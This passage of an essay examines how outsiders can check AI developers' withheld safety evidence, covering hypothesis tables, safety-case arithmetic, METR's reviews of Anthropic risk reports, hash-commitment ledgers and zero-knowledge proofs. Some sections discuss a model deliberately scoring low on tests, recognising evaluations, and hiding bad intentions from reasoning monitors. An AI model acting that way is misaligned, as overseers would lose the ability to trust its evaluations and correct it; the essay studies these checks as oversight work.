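| Low score | Consistent | Consistent | Consistent |
| Better prompts and tools did not raise the score | Consistent (90%) | Inconsistent (30%) | Consistent (80%) |
| Its written reasoning shows no sign that it recognised the test | Consistent (90%) | Consistent (90%) | Inconsistent (40%) |
| An older, weaker model scored higher | Inconsistent (10%) | Consistent (50%) | Consistent (50%) |

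The low score does not help choose between the explanations, although a careless report might present it as proof that the model lacks the ability. Each explanation has one inconsistency, so Heuer's method produces a tie.

Bayes' rule breaks the tie by accounting for how strong each inconsistency is and how likely each explanation was to begin with. Suppose the starting chances were 50% for lack of ability, 40% for a weak test and 10% for holding back. Multiplying each by the percentages in its column and rescaling the results to total 100% gives 37%, 49% and 14%. This calculation assumes that the pieces of evidence are independent once the explanation is fixed. The weak test is now the leading explanation, but only because of the older model's score. The developer should check that score before publishing, because if it turned out to be a labelling mistake, the chance that the model lacks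 the ability would rise to 74%.

Agencies in the US and Britain have taught Heuer's method for years with little evidence that it works. *The "analysis of competing hypotheses" in intelligence analysis* (Dhami, Belton and Mandel, 2019) reports a controlled trial with 50 British analysts. A random half received a half-day of training and were told to use the method. Every analyst then had to decide which of four invented tribes a captured man belonged to, using each tribe's share of the population and 12 facts about him. The best answer had a 46% chance of being right. It was chosen by 36% of the trained analysts and 33% of the others, compared with the 25% expected from random guessing.

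The training did change how people worked. Sixty percent of the trained analysts checked how sensitive their conclusion was to their assumptions, compared with 4% of the untrained analysts. But only 12% of the trained analysts used the tribes' population shares, compared with 52% of the untrained, probably because the method has no step for them. Most of the trained analysts also had ties, and more than a third reached a conclusion that did not match their own table.

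The trial was too small to rule out a useful benefit, because the three-point difference in correct answers has a margin of error of roughly 27 points. Only five of the 25 trained analysts followed the rule of counting inconsistencies alone, so the result applies to the method as people use it in practice. The task was also tidier than real intelligence work, but Dhami and colleagues thought this should have made the method easier to apply.

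Martha Whitesmith tested the method on an intelligence scenario in 2019 and found that it reduced neither confirmation bias nor the effect of the order in which people saw the evidence. Most earlier trials were very small. In one with 24 people, the method reduced confirmation bias among novices but not among experienced analysts.

A different technique did much better on the tribe problem. In *Boosting intelligence analysts' judgment accuracy*, Mandel, Karvetski and Dhami (2018) mathematically adjusted each analyst's probabilities to make them coherent, so that the chances of the four tribes added up to 100%, for example. Averaging the adjusted probabilities across analysts then brought the total reduction in error to 61%. An AI developer could do the same with its own specialists if they write down their estimates before discussing them. The table is still worth publishing because it shows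 outsiders which explanations the company considered and usually reveals nothing hazardous.

### Adding up the doubts in a safety case

A safety case is a structured argument, with evidence for each step, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. In *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases*, Barrett, Fox and colleagues (2025) expect developers to argue for their own product and want someone to argue against it. Under their proposal, the team that writes the case looks for weaknesses first. The company then appoints internal specialists who did not help write it to do the same, and finally outsiders look for anything the others missed. The writing team fixes or answers the doubts it can and records the rest, but it may not rely on a claim while a serious doubt about it is unresolved.

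Anthropic has tried internal review of this kind. In October 2025, it published a pilot report on the risk of sabotage by its models, together with a review by its Alignment Stress-Testing team, which had not written the report. It also had a Claude model review its August 2026 risk report. A model can read a long report and all its evidence quickly, but it may have the same blind spots as the models under review, so it would be a poor sole reviewer of a report on whether Claude models deceive their makers. Human colleagues have a conflict of interest, because their employer wants to release the model and they may own shares in the company.

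Barrett and colleagues also tried to put numbers on the doubts that remain. One of their examples is a claim that a company could detect a new kind of AI-enabled cyberattack and take its model offline within seven days. For this to be true, monitoring must detect the attack within a day, staff must update the safety case within five days, and executives must shut the model down within another day. With illustrative confidence of 60%, 90% and 80% in these steps, the confidence that all three will work is:

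0.6 × 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.432, or about 43%

This multiplication assumes that the steps succeed or fail independently, which is doubtful when they share a budget and staff. If the failures overlap as much as possible, the figure rises to 60%, the confidence in the weakest step. If they never overlap, it falls to 30%, because the steps' chances of failure (40%, 10% and 20%) add up to 70%. A developer that doesn't know how the steps are related should report the whole range.

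The full example includes four supporting assumptions, such as the relevance of the evidence for each step, which reduce the result to about 20%. To be 95% confident in a claim with seven parts, the developer would need about 99.3% confidence in each. This claim is only a small part of a safety case, so the whole argument would need even higher confidence in each part.

The arithmetic can also give careful authors lower scores, because every extra step they spell out reduces the score, even if a less careful author relied on the same step without mentioning it. A company could therefore improve its score by leaving steps out. It would do better to add a second, independent way of supporting the weakest step. If two independent monitoring systems each had a 60% chance of detecting the attack, at least one would detect it 84% of the time.

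*Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* describes an experiment in which 50 simulated experts, all copies of one small OpenAI model, supplied the probabilities. They put a 67% chance on the doubt that developers have incentives not to shut a model down. Repeated runs usually gave similar answers, but copies of one model can repeat the same mistake. The panel's forecasts were better calibrated than a public forecasting site's on 100 selected questions, which is encouraging but weak evidence that it can judge safety cases. The paper is more persuasive on the value of assigning probabilities at all, since an author who has to write "60%" beside a step will at least notice that the step is weak.

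### What an outsider can learn from a review

A bare statement that a review took place is only weak evidence that a report is sound. Suppose 30% of draft reports contain a serious error, and authors correct every error that a reviewer finds. If a thorough review catches 60% of these errors, 12% of published reports will still contain one. If a token review catches 10%, the figure is 27%. An outsider who thinks the two kinds of review are equally likely should expect about 20%. More detail about the review helps mainly by letting the outsider judge which kind took place.

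| What the developer publishes | What an outsider learns | What could still mislead |
|---|---|---|
| A statement that review occurred | Someone else probably read the report | The review may have taken an hour |
| Reviewers' names and roles | Whether they had relevant expertise and were independent of the authors | They may not be free to speak |
| A list of changes | What the reviewers found and how the authors responded | The authors may omit objections they rejected |
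| Dissents | Which conclusions are still in dispute among people who saw the evidence | An absence of dissent may mean that people were afraid to disagree |

Published dissents are the most useful of these, because they show outsiders which conclusions to doubt. In 1978 the Senate committee recommended that estimates openly state differences of judgment and the assumptions and evidence behind each view. A dissent is also more informative if it identifies the dissenter by name or at least by role, as the 2002 Iraq white paper showed by leaving the nuclear experts unnamed. If the dissenter was playing devil's advocate, the developer must say so. One of Colby's deputies suggested putting such objections in a clearly labeled annex, so that readers would not mistake an assigned argument for a specialist's real opinion.

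A list of the changes made in response to review is the next best thing, and it is safer to publish than the evidence. For example, a developer could write, "We lowered our confidence from high to moderate because a reviewer found that two studies used the same questions." This reveals nothing an attacker could use, and it shows that the reviewer had enough access to find the problem and enough influence to get it fixed. The reviewers' names add less on their own, but publishing them makes a false account of the review riskier for the company because the reviewers could contradict it.

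Developers could also publish how much their reviewers' findings overlapped. Suppose two people review a report separately. The first finds 12 flaws, and the second finds 10, including 6 of the first reviewer's 12. This suggests that the second reviewer finds about half of all flaws, so the report has about 20. Together they have found 16, which leaves about 4. The number left is probably higher, because both reviewers tend to find the obvious flaws and miss the subtle ones.

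## Outside reviewers who see the evidence

A reviewer with access is an outsider who sees withheld evidence and tells the public what it supports. Unlike colleagues who challenge a report, this reviewer is not an employee of the company that will publish it. Readers can judge the reviewer, although they still cannot check the evidence themselves. The best-documented example in AI is METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, that tests advanced models and has reviewed several of Anthropic's risk reports.

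### How trust passes through a reviewer

A reviewer's verdict depends on what the reviewer saw. If the company picks the documents, the reviewer may approve a sound argument based on incomplete evidence. The choice of questions matters just as much, because a reviewer asked only whether a report supports its conclusion may never hear of a test the report leaves out. A reviewer who depends on the company's fees also has a reason to be lenient, and an unpaid reviewer who hopes to be invited back has a similar but weaker reason.

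The developer may also have the power to edit, delay or block the review. Suppose an outsider thinks there is a 20% chance that a developer's report is unsound, and that the reviewer criticises 80% of unsound reports and 10% of sound ones. A favourable review lowers that chance to about 5%, even if the developer could have blocked it, because the developer has no reason to block a favourable review.

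A developer's veto over a review affects what outsiders can infer when no review appears. If they know that a review was under way and that the developer would block any criticism, the absence of a review should raise their estimate of the chance that the report is unsound to 67%. If they never knew about the review, they learn very little from its absence, and the developer can use its veto without consequence. In early 2026, Anthropic had a general veto over METR's reviews but let METR say publicly that they were in progress, which made the veto much less useful for hiding criticism. A veto can still do harm if the reviewer softens criticism to avoid being blocked, because favourable reviews are then weaker evidence that the report is sound.

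### Legislators and bank examiners

US law requires the intelligence agencies to keep the House and Senate intelligence committees informed of their activities. The committees can issue subpoenas and influence budgets, so they can choose their own questions, as the Senate committee did when it compared the secret 2002 estimate on Iraq with the public white paper. But in practice the executive branch decides what stays classified, so the public could read only part of the Senate committee's 2020 review of the assessment on Russian interference.

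The committees also depend on the agencies for practical things such as a place to read the evidence. When the Senate committee investigated the CIA's interrogation of terrorism suspects, its staff worked through about six million pages on computers in a building the CIA provided. In March 2014 the committee's chair, Dianne Feinstein, told the Senate that the CIA had removed more than 900 documents from those computers. The CIA's inspector general later found that five agency employees had improperly accessed the committee's part of the network. Feinstein could complain on the Senate floor, and the committee published a long summary of its report that December. A small nonprofit in the same position would have had much less leverage.

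Anthropic compares its arrangement with METR to bank supervision, in which regulators station examiners inside the largest banks. US examiners have a legal right to see a bank's records, and their agencies can order the bank to change. The public learns very little from these examiners because their findings on individual banks are confidential. Legal authority also does not help if regulators fail to use it in time. When Silicon Valley Bank failed in March 2023, it had 31 open supervisory findings, and the Federal Reserve's own review concluded that supervisors had not done enough to make the bank fix its problems.

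### The agreements of October and November 2026

On October 15, 2026, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* that it had started giving a METR team "employee-like access". The company wants evaluators who have expertise in testing advanced models, hold no shares in it and do not depend on it financially.

Dmytro Sizov (2026), in a Ukrainian report for InternetUA, quotes the main terms of METR's arrangement with Anthropic. Anthropic gives six METR researchers company laptops, office space, internal tools and roughly the same access as its own risk-assessment teams. It encourages its employees to talk to them as they would to colleagues. METR publishes its own assessments of the company's risks, incidents and practices. Anthropic cannot veto these assessments, but it can require redactions in narrow categories set in advance, such as customer data, legally privileged material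 and model architectures. METR may say publicly whether it thinks a redaction was justified, as long as it does not reveal the redacted information.

These terms apply only to METR. Anthropic's other evaluators, including SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture, get less access and more limited rights to publish.

In mid-November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced agreements with four organisations: METR, Apollo Research (which tests models for deception), Transluce (a nonprofit that builds tools for examining AI behaviour) and Goodfire (a company that studies models' internal workings). Each works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and request delays.

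| | METR at Anthropic | OpenAI's four assessors | Senate intelligence committee | US bank examiners |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Access | Close to that of Anthropic's own risk staff | Within a scope agreed with OpenAI | Agencies must keep it informed | Legal right to a bank's records |
| Publication | METR publishes, with narrow redactions | Assessors publish, with redactions and possible delays | Committee publishes what the executive declassifies | Findings on individual banks stay secret |
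| Power over the institution | None | None | Subpoenas and influence over budgets | Orders and fines |

Delays are a bigger problem in AI than in most fields because companies replace their models quickly. METR published one review of Anthropic's February 2026 risk report on May 8. By then Anthropic had disclosed Mythos Preview, a more capable model that the review did not cover. A company's right to delay should therefore have a time limit, and the reviewer should be free to say that the company has used that right.

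### Government institutes as reviewers

The UK AI Security Institute and its US counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), also test models before their public release. In a survey response published by the Future of Life Institute (2025), OpenAI said that both had tested its models. It also said it had given outside assessors early versions of o3 and the final launch candidates. OpenAI reports assessors' findings in its system cards "where possible and relevant", so it decides which findings to include.

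The two institutes have sometimes had different access. In late 2024, they jointly tested models from Anthropic and OpenAI before release and published the results. By September 2025, OpenAI was describing separate projects. CAISI had looked for security flaws in ChatGPT agent and found two new ones. The British institute had attacked OpenAI's safeguards against biological misuse, with access to non-public material such as versions of the model that did not refuse requests. This access was deeper for that question, because testers could see what the model would do if the safeguards failed.

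Government testers can use secret information about real threats, which a nonprofit usually can't. But much of what they find reaches the public through the developer. The British testers' worrying result on Mythos 5, for example, became public because Anthropic put it in its system card. If an institute could publish a short statement of its own, even one without results, readers could at least check whether the card described the institute's work fairly.

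### METR's early reviews of Anthropic

In its October 2025 pilot report on sabotage, Anthropic argued that its Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 models were very unlikely to take harmful actions on their own that contributed to a catastrophe. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) covers both the argument and the redactions. METR saw the full text and examined what the redactions covered, whether the stated reasons for them were right, whether they balanced the company's interests fairly against the public's, and whether they hid any of the basis for METR's own disagreements. It found the redactions justified on balance.

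METR also asked Anthropic to confirm a list of assumptions about the model, and one of the answers proved unreliable. Anthropic first indicated that training had put negligible pressure on the model's written reasoning. Such pressure could teach a model to keep bad intentions out of its reasoning, where monitors look for them. When METR asked for details, Anthropic investigated, found that the pressure might not have been negligible, and revised parts of its report. METR wanted to check the other answers by interviewing employees who had not seen them, but had completed only one interview when it published.

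For the next report, on Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic redacted five passages. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) assesses the labels Anthropic gave these passages as well as their contents. Anthropic had labelled four of them intellectual property, but METR thought one of the four was only commercially sensitive. METR would have labelled the fifth "public safety and operational security" instead of "public safety". It thought publishing any of the five would have had some downside for Anthropic without much improving public understanding of the risk, although Anthropic could have released some information from one of them. The redacted text had little influence on METR's conclusions.

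METR agreed with Anthropic that the risk was "very low but not negligible", but it had two major objections to Anthropic's argument. Opus 4.6 might have recognised the alignment tests as tests, which would make its good behaviour in them less reassuring, and Anthropic had little evidence of the limits of the model's abilities. METR added that it would have been less confident if the public had not already been using the model for weeks without a major incident.

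Anthropic then revised its report, and METR dropped two significant criticisms and six minor ones from an updated review. METR published both versions of the review, so readers could see which objections the revision had answered. METR also disclosed that it had reworded one minor criticism during Anthropic's check for confidential information, because the original wording revealed too much about how training had changed between models.

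### A survey of sixteen employees

METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) is more critical. The section concerned the danger that a model could do scientific research, especially AI research, without people. Anthropic argued, mainly from a survey of 16 of its own staff, that Opus 4.6 was not close to this. The key question was whether, with modest improvements to its tools, the model could replace an entry-level researcher within three months. The lowest available answer was "unlikely", which meant anything under 50%, so the survey would have looked just as reassuring if all 16 had put the chance at 40%.

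Five of them had at first given a more worrying answer. Anthropic contacted those five and then reported that no participant believed the model met the threshold. METR repeated in its earlier Opus 4.6 review that all five had changed their answers. It learned only in later correspondence that one of them had never directly answered the question. METR called Anthropic's statement inaccurate and expected the company to correct it. The episode also shows how a reviewer can pass on a company's mistake in good faith. Even after the correction, METR had seen only summaries of the follow-up conversations.

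METR agreed that the risk was very low, but thought Anthropic's evidence "inadequate to establish this". It would probably have disagreed with the conclusion if it had relied on the risk report alone. It was persuaded by its own tests and because, after months of public use, there were no credible reports of the model having automated any dangerous field of research. A summary that said only that METR agreed with Anthropic would be accurate but very misleading.

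### When most of the evidence stays private

In its August 2026 risk report, Anthropic told the public that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) recounts that Anthropic was less certain in the private version. Its central estimate was just under 2. Anthropic thought this was more likely too high than too low, but also considered a true figure above 2 plausible. METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one indicator in the private report, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

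Although the public wording was not false, it expressed less uncertainty than the private text, as happened with the 2002 white paper on Iraq. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) accepts that the models Anthropic had on July 15 posed a low risk of catastrophe. But METR thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. Only someone who had read both versions could have pointed out the difference.

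On the same day, November 5, METR published a larger study of how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's work. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff spent eleven weeks at the company. METR held about fifteen interviews and examined internal data on test scores, computing, headcount and AI use. It took no payment, but Anthropic gave it free use of its models.

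METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models' abilities on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though METR would not have been surprised if the true figure were near 1.3 or 3 times as fast. In its summary, Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (2026) reported that Anthropic was developing AI "around twice as quickly as it was a year ago", but omitted the range and the restriction to well-specified tasks.

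METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) opens with a statement that METR could share its main conclusions freely, but that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative for them. Anthropic said it aimed to remove confidential information "that could accelerate other AI developers". METR included a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. METR had started the study two months before the October announcement, and Anthropic could redact any non-public information in it. That right is much broader than the one in the October terms, which covers only narrow categories. The next few assessments should show how much difference those terms make.

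Anthropic's reason is plausible, since its rivals would like to read a study of how it improves its models so quickly. But readers lost a good deal of information. The main published evidence is a set of test scores that had improved 1.9 times as fast as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Other reasonable analyses of the scores gave 1.1 to 2.9, and including other companies' models gave 1.4. METR's overall estimate of "about two" is close to the figure from these scores alone, so a sceptic can reach nearly the same estimate without trusting METR's reading of the redacted evidence. METR's guess that AI itself caused about 80% of the acceleration is much harder to check from outside.

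### Grading assurance by depth of access

These reviews differed greatly in depth, but a company could call any of them "independent review". In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Miles Brundage and colleagues propose a scale to prevent this. Their AI Assurance Levels run from AAL-1, an audit of a particular system over a limited time, to AAL-4, continuous verification designed to work even if the company is trying to deceive the auditor. A higher level means that readers can rely more on the audit's findings, whether those findings are good or bad for the company.

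METR's first reviews belong near the bottom of such a scale. They lasted weeks or months and depended on what Anthropic sent. In the 2025 review, for example, METR could not directly verify Anthropic's estimates of how much more computing power had gone into the newer model. The October 2026 arrangement is deeper because METR's staff can examine the evidence themselves and talk to employees as questions come up. To withstand deception, they would also need original records that the company could not have altered or selected, and the freedom to choose whom they interview.

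Brundage and colleagues also want auditors to examine the whole organisation as well as its models, and they discuss the risks of letting the audited company pay the auditor. The scale would help readers, but a single grade for a company could hide large gaps. For example, an auditor might have excellent access to a model and almost none to the company's records of security incidents. Giving a level for each important claim would be safer.

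### How far the reviewers can be independent

SE Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that it is not. METR has acknowledged that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a research centre that also hosts some of those employees. Gyges argues that accountants with such ties would have to withdraw from an audit. Gyges also argues that METR has too few people and that Anthropic could revoke any authority METR has.

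METR has shown some independence by telling the public that Anthropic had misreported a survey, that a central argument was inadequate and that the company might have crossed a warning threshold. But friends can disagree openly about such findings and still share unexamined assumptions, such as which dangers deserve attention. Reviewers from other professions would help, as would a rule like the one in US banking that makes senior examiners wait a year before working for a bank they examined.

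Gyges is right that Anthropic can end the arrangement. Cancelling it would now be embarrassing because the company has promoted it publicly, but Anthropic could gradually reduce access without attracting much attention. A fixed term and an explicit right for METR to announce any reduction would help, though neither is as strong as a legal right of access.

The reviews are also narrow. METR did not examine the chemical and biological sections of the February 2026 report, and acknowledged that it lacked the expertise to judge automated research in those fields. Apollo Research's assessment of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol covered strategic deception, scheming and sabotage, according to its *Scheming research*. Narrow reviews can still work well, and the 1976 competition between intelligence teams went best on narrow technical questions. They mislead only when a company advertises a review of one danger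 as a review of the whole model.

The shortage of reviewers is harder to fix. METR's November study took about six person-months of work, while at least 200 Anthropic employees see each full risk report. METR also works with OpenAI, and its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) covers Google and Meta as well. If METR overlooks a kind of problem, it may do so in its reviews of all four companies.

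More reviewers would reduce this problem, but secrets could then leak from more places. METR (2026) disclosed that attackers stole one of its access keys for public models in March and, in May, tried to reach internal data through an endpoint that METR had exposed by mistake. METR believes they got no sensitive information, but it treated both incidents as near-misses. Some checking doesn't require secrets. In EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026), Irene Solaiman, policy chief at the AI company Hugging Face, argues that expertise and repeatable tests matter alongside access.

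Nobody yet knows how these arrangements will work under pressure. In all four of its reviews described here, METR agreed with Anthropic that the risk was low. It has not had to tell the public that a model was too dangerous while Anthropic was preparing to release it.

### What a reviewer's statement should contain

A reader who will never see the evidence needs to know the following:

1. What the reviewer saw, and what it requested but did not get. "We read summaries of the interviews" is much weaker than "we chose the people and interviewed them".
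2. Who set the questions, and which parts of the company's report the reviewer did not examine.
3. Any payment, free services, shares, close personal ties or recent employment that connect the reviewer to the company.
4. What rights the company had over the text, and whether it used them to cut, reword or delay anything.
5. Whether the redacted material affected the conclusions, and whether the reviewer thinks the redactions were justified.
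6. Where the reviewer still disagrees with the company, where the reviewers disagree with each other, and which criticisms they dropped after seeing more evidence.
7. What the reviewer would have concluded from the public evidence alone.

Reviewers could easily forget the last item, but it lets readers decide how much to rely on them. Suppose a reviewer reports that a safety claim is 60% likely to be true given only the public evidence, and 95% likely given the private evidence as well. A reader who fully trusts the reviewer can use 95%, and one who doesn't trust the reviewer at all can stay at 60%. A reader who thinks there is a 20% chance that the company misled the reviewer, and who would fall back on the public evidence in that case, should use about 88%.

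## Cryptographic proof and published samples in place of full evidence

A developer can sometimes let outsiders check part of a claim without showing them the evidence or asking them to trust a reviewer. In spring 2026, Anthropic and Google both tried this with results they considered too dangerous to publish. Anthropic described a few of the software flaws its model had found and published digital fingerprints of some others. Google published a mathematical proof about a design it kept secret for breaking widely used encryption.

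### How a hash commitment works

A hash function turns a file of any length into a short string of fixed length. The same file always gives the same string, and changing a single comma gives a completely different one. With a good hash function, nobody knows a practical way to recover the file from the string or to find two files with the same string. The owner can therefore publish the string without revealing the file, and cannot later swap the file for another. Publishing the string is called a hash commitment.

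Anthropic keeps a public ledger of such commitments for flaws that its Claude models find in open-source software, using a hash function called SHA-3-512. Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) explains the procedure:

1. Anthropic writes up the flaw as a structured text file. The file gives the project, the flaw's location, a technical description, the steps to reproduce it and the severity ratings, along with a separate hash of the code that demonstrates the flaw.
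2. It sorts the fields and removes the spaces between them, so that everyone who hashes the same finding gets the same result.
3. It publishes the hash and a date. Once it has told the software's maintainers, it adds the severity ratings.
4. When the maintainers' time to fix the flaw runs out, it publishes the file. Anyone can then hash the file and compare the result with the ledger.

A short or predictable document also needs random padding. Suppose a developer commits to the sentence "The model scored 43% on the test". An outsider can hash all 101 versions of the sentence, from 0% to 100%, and see which one matches. If the developer first adds a random string of 128 ones and zeros, the outsider would have to try about 2¹²⁸ strings for each score, which is impossible in practice. The developer later reveals the padding along with the document. Anthropic lists no padding among the fields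 it hashes. This probably does little harm, because nobody could guess a page of technical description word for word, but if the document were only a test score or a yes-or-no verdict, an outsider could work it out from the hash.

A hash also shows that the document existed by the date outsiders first had a copy of the hash. The "date committed" in the ledger comes from Anthropic's own records and can be earlier than the day the company computed the hash. Readers who need a reliable date can get one from an independent copy. For example, Coopersmith (2026), in *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard*, copied the ledger's first headline count, 1,596 reported flaws, to a public mailing list the day after it appeared. Someone could preserve the hashes in the same way.

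A hash doesn't show whether the hidden document is true. Anthropic's researchers admitted in April that the files behind their first hashes "could be empty". A developer can also mislead people by choosing which documents to open. It could publish hashes of two files, one predicting that a model will pass a test and the other that it will fail, then open only the correct one.

A complete list is the best protection against selective opening. Anthropic never removes a hash from its ledger, so readers can count the ones it has not opened. VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026), an analysis by a company that sells data on software flaws, counts about 1,654 findings marked as duplicates and another 419 withdrawn. But if Anthropic withdraws a finding before opening it, readers only ever see the hash and the date, so they can't tell whether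 the withdrawal was a routine correction or an embarrassing mistake.

Publishing a hash also takes almost no effort, so it gives readers little reason to trust the developer unless the developer has to open the file by a fixed date. In June, Garrity's *Observations on Anthropic's Vulnerability Disclosure Ledger* reported that ten findings had passed Anthropic's 90-day limit and were still closed. Anthropic did not update the ledger between its launch on May 22 and early September, according to Garrity's *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In* (2026). In November, Anthropic's *Updating our coordinated vulnerability disclosure policy timelines* (2026) cut the limit to 30 days for the most serious flaws and 45 for the rest. The shorter limits make the published hashes more valuable if Anthropic meets those limits.

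### The Mythos Preview announcement

Anthropic claimed in April that Mythos Preview had found thousands of serious flaws. More than 99% of them were still unpatched, so *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) could describe only a handful. One was a 27-year-old bug in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, that let an attacker crash a machine remotely. Another was a 16-year-old bug in FFmpeg, a heavily tested video-processing program. The researchers published 15 hashes for other findings, including attacks on web browsers and a way to bypass a phone's lock screen. They promised to reveal the finding behind each hash within 135 days of reporting the flaw.

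Any one of these examples was enough to show that the model could find old, subtle bugs in well-tested software, but together they showed much less about how often it succeeded. In the OpenBSD case, the run that found the bug cost less than $50, but Carlini and colleagues had made about a thousand runs for just under $20,000 in total. They warned that the smaller figure makes sense only in hindsight.

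Carlini and colleagues relied on human checks for the undisclosed flaws. Security contractors reviewed 198 of the model's reports and agreed exactly with its severity rating in 89% of cases. The researchers wrote that if this held for the rest, Anthropic would have found over a thousand more critical flaws and thousands more of high severity.

In *Mythos and Cybersecurity*, published on Schneier on Security, the security specialist Bruce Schneier and David Lie called the announcement a "highlight reel". They accepted that Anthropic seemed to be acting responsibly, but complained that it had not published how often the model flagged sound code as faulty, so outsiders couldn't tell whether the successes were typical. The complaint was fair, because agreement about how serious a flaw is doesn't show how many of the model's other reports were false alarms.

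Outsiders with access to the model could test its abilities without seeing the list of flaws. According to the AI Security Institute's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*, the model succeeded on 73% of expert-level hacking exercises. It was also the first model to complete a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts. The British testers estimated that the attack would take a person 20 hours. Their network had no active defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms, so they could not say whether the model would succeed against a well-protected company. The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack* reports that a newer version later completed all of the institute's simulations.

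In June, *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), by the research group Epoch AI, combined public evidence from about fifteen benchmarks. These mostly measure how well a model can turn a known flaw into a working attack. On this measure, Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend (90% confidence interval 3 to 13 months).

The number of flaws found, which attracted most of the attention in April, was weaker evidence of a leap in ability than tests that outsiders could run themselves. In May, reports of serious flaws from 21 large organisations were 262% above their 2025 level, but Anthropic had also offered up to $100 million in credits to search for them, and earlier models might have found many of the same bugs with the same spending. The security company AISLE reported that small public models could recognise several of the flaws Anthropic had showcased. In the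 widely audited program curl, Mythos Preview found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms.

By November 2, Anthropic (2026) had published the following totals, which include findings by its other models.

| Stage | Findings |
|---|---|
| Candidates | 37,966 |
| Reviewed by outside security firms | 6,376 |
| Confirmed as real by those firms | 6,009 |
| Reported to maintainers | 5,087 |
| Reported to maintainers without the firms' review | 3,225 |
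| Patched, to Anthropic's knowledge | 629 |
| Hashes in the ledger | 7,349 |

VulnCheck found 217 ledger entries marked as fixed, about a third of the number of patches Anthropic reports. It also traced 442 entries in the public catalogue of software flaws to Anthropic, roughly 0.5% of the year's total.

The April claim of "thousands" has held up reasonably well, but outsiders still have to take some of it on trust. Anthropic has published a comparison of severity ratings for 1,868 findings that the firms reviewed, and the firms rated 1,411 of these high or critical. The other confirmed findings probably include more at those levels.

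### When a sample supports a claim about the rest

The same severity ratings show how an average can mislead. The firms agreed exactly with Claude on 88% of the 1,868 findings, close to the 89% reported in April. But they agreed on only 170 of the 302 findings that Claude had rated critical, or 56%. The overall rate was still high because Claude had rated most of the findings "high" severity, and the firms agreed on 96% of those. In all, the firms rated 189 findings critical. A reader who in April had applied the 89% figure to the critical flaws would have been far too confident.

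Anthropic's 94.2% rate of confirmed findings has a similar weakness. The firms reviewed 6,376 candidates. A random sample of that size would have a margin of error of about half a percentage point, but Anthropic gave priority to the most serious findings, so the other 31,590 could be quite different. The share of all candidates that are real could be anywhere from 16%, if every unreviewed one is false, to 99%, if they are all real. The true figure is presumably much closer to 99%, but the sample alone can't establish this.

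There is already some evidence that the rate varies. In October, Anthropic's *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026) offered free scans to projects that wanted them. VulnCheck notes that this service leaves the checking to maintainers, and that curl's maintainers rejected 19 of the 34 published reports as not being vulnerabilities. Curl is an unusually hard case because experts have searched it so thoroughly, but a reader who expected 94% of those reports to be valid would have been badly wrong.

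Samples would be much better evidence if developers combined them with hash commitments. A developer would first publish a hash of every item on the list, then use a public source of randomness that it doesn't control, such as a later lottery draw, to choose which items a reviewer inspects in private. If the reviewer checks 100 items and finds nothing wrong, readers can be 95% confident that fewer than about 3% of the items are bad, because a list with 3% bad items would pass only 0.97¹⁰⁰, or 4.8%, of the time. The same 100 checks are enough for a list of 5,000 or 50,000.

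With a small part of the effort it has already spent, Anthropic could have reviewed a random 300 of its candidates and estimated the overall rate of real flaws to within about six percentage points. But reviewers would have spent some of their time on minor bugs while serious ones waited.

A random sample is representative of all the findings only if it is drawn from a complete list. Anthropic has little reason to leave out flaws its model finds in other people's software, since a longer list makes the model look more capable. A developer listing its own safety tests does have a reason to leave out the worst results, and readers could not tell from a random sample that those results were missing from the list.

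### Google's hidden quantum circuits

A zero-knowledge proof is a cryptographic proof that a statement is true which reveals nothing else about the secret behind it. Trail of Bits' *We beat Google's zero-knowledge proof of quantum cryptanalysis* gives a simple example, in which a public program adds two secret numbers and publishes the answer, 5. With the right software, the person who ran the program can produce a short proof that it got 5 from numbers they know. Anyone can check the proof without learning whether the numbers were 2 and 3 or 1 and 4.

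On March 31, 2026, Google used such a proof to support a claim about elliptic-curve cryptography, which protects Bitcoin, much web traffic and many other systems. A large enough quantum computer could break this cryptography. Babbush, Zalcman and colleagues (2026) reported in *Securing Elliptic Curve Cryptocurrencies against Quantum Vulnerabilities* that such a computer could be much smaller than experts had thought, but they withheld the quantum circuits, the detailed sequences of operations it would run. In *Safeguarding cryptocurrency by disclosing quantum vulnerabilities responsibly* (Babbush and Neven, 2026), Google explained that it had consulted the US government and wanted to avoid giving attackers a plan. It also worried that an unsupported estimate could cause panic in cryptocurrency markets.

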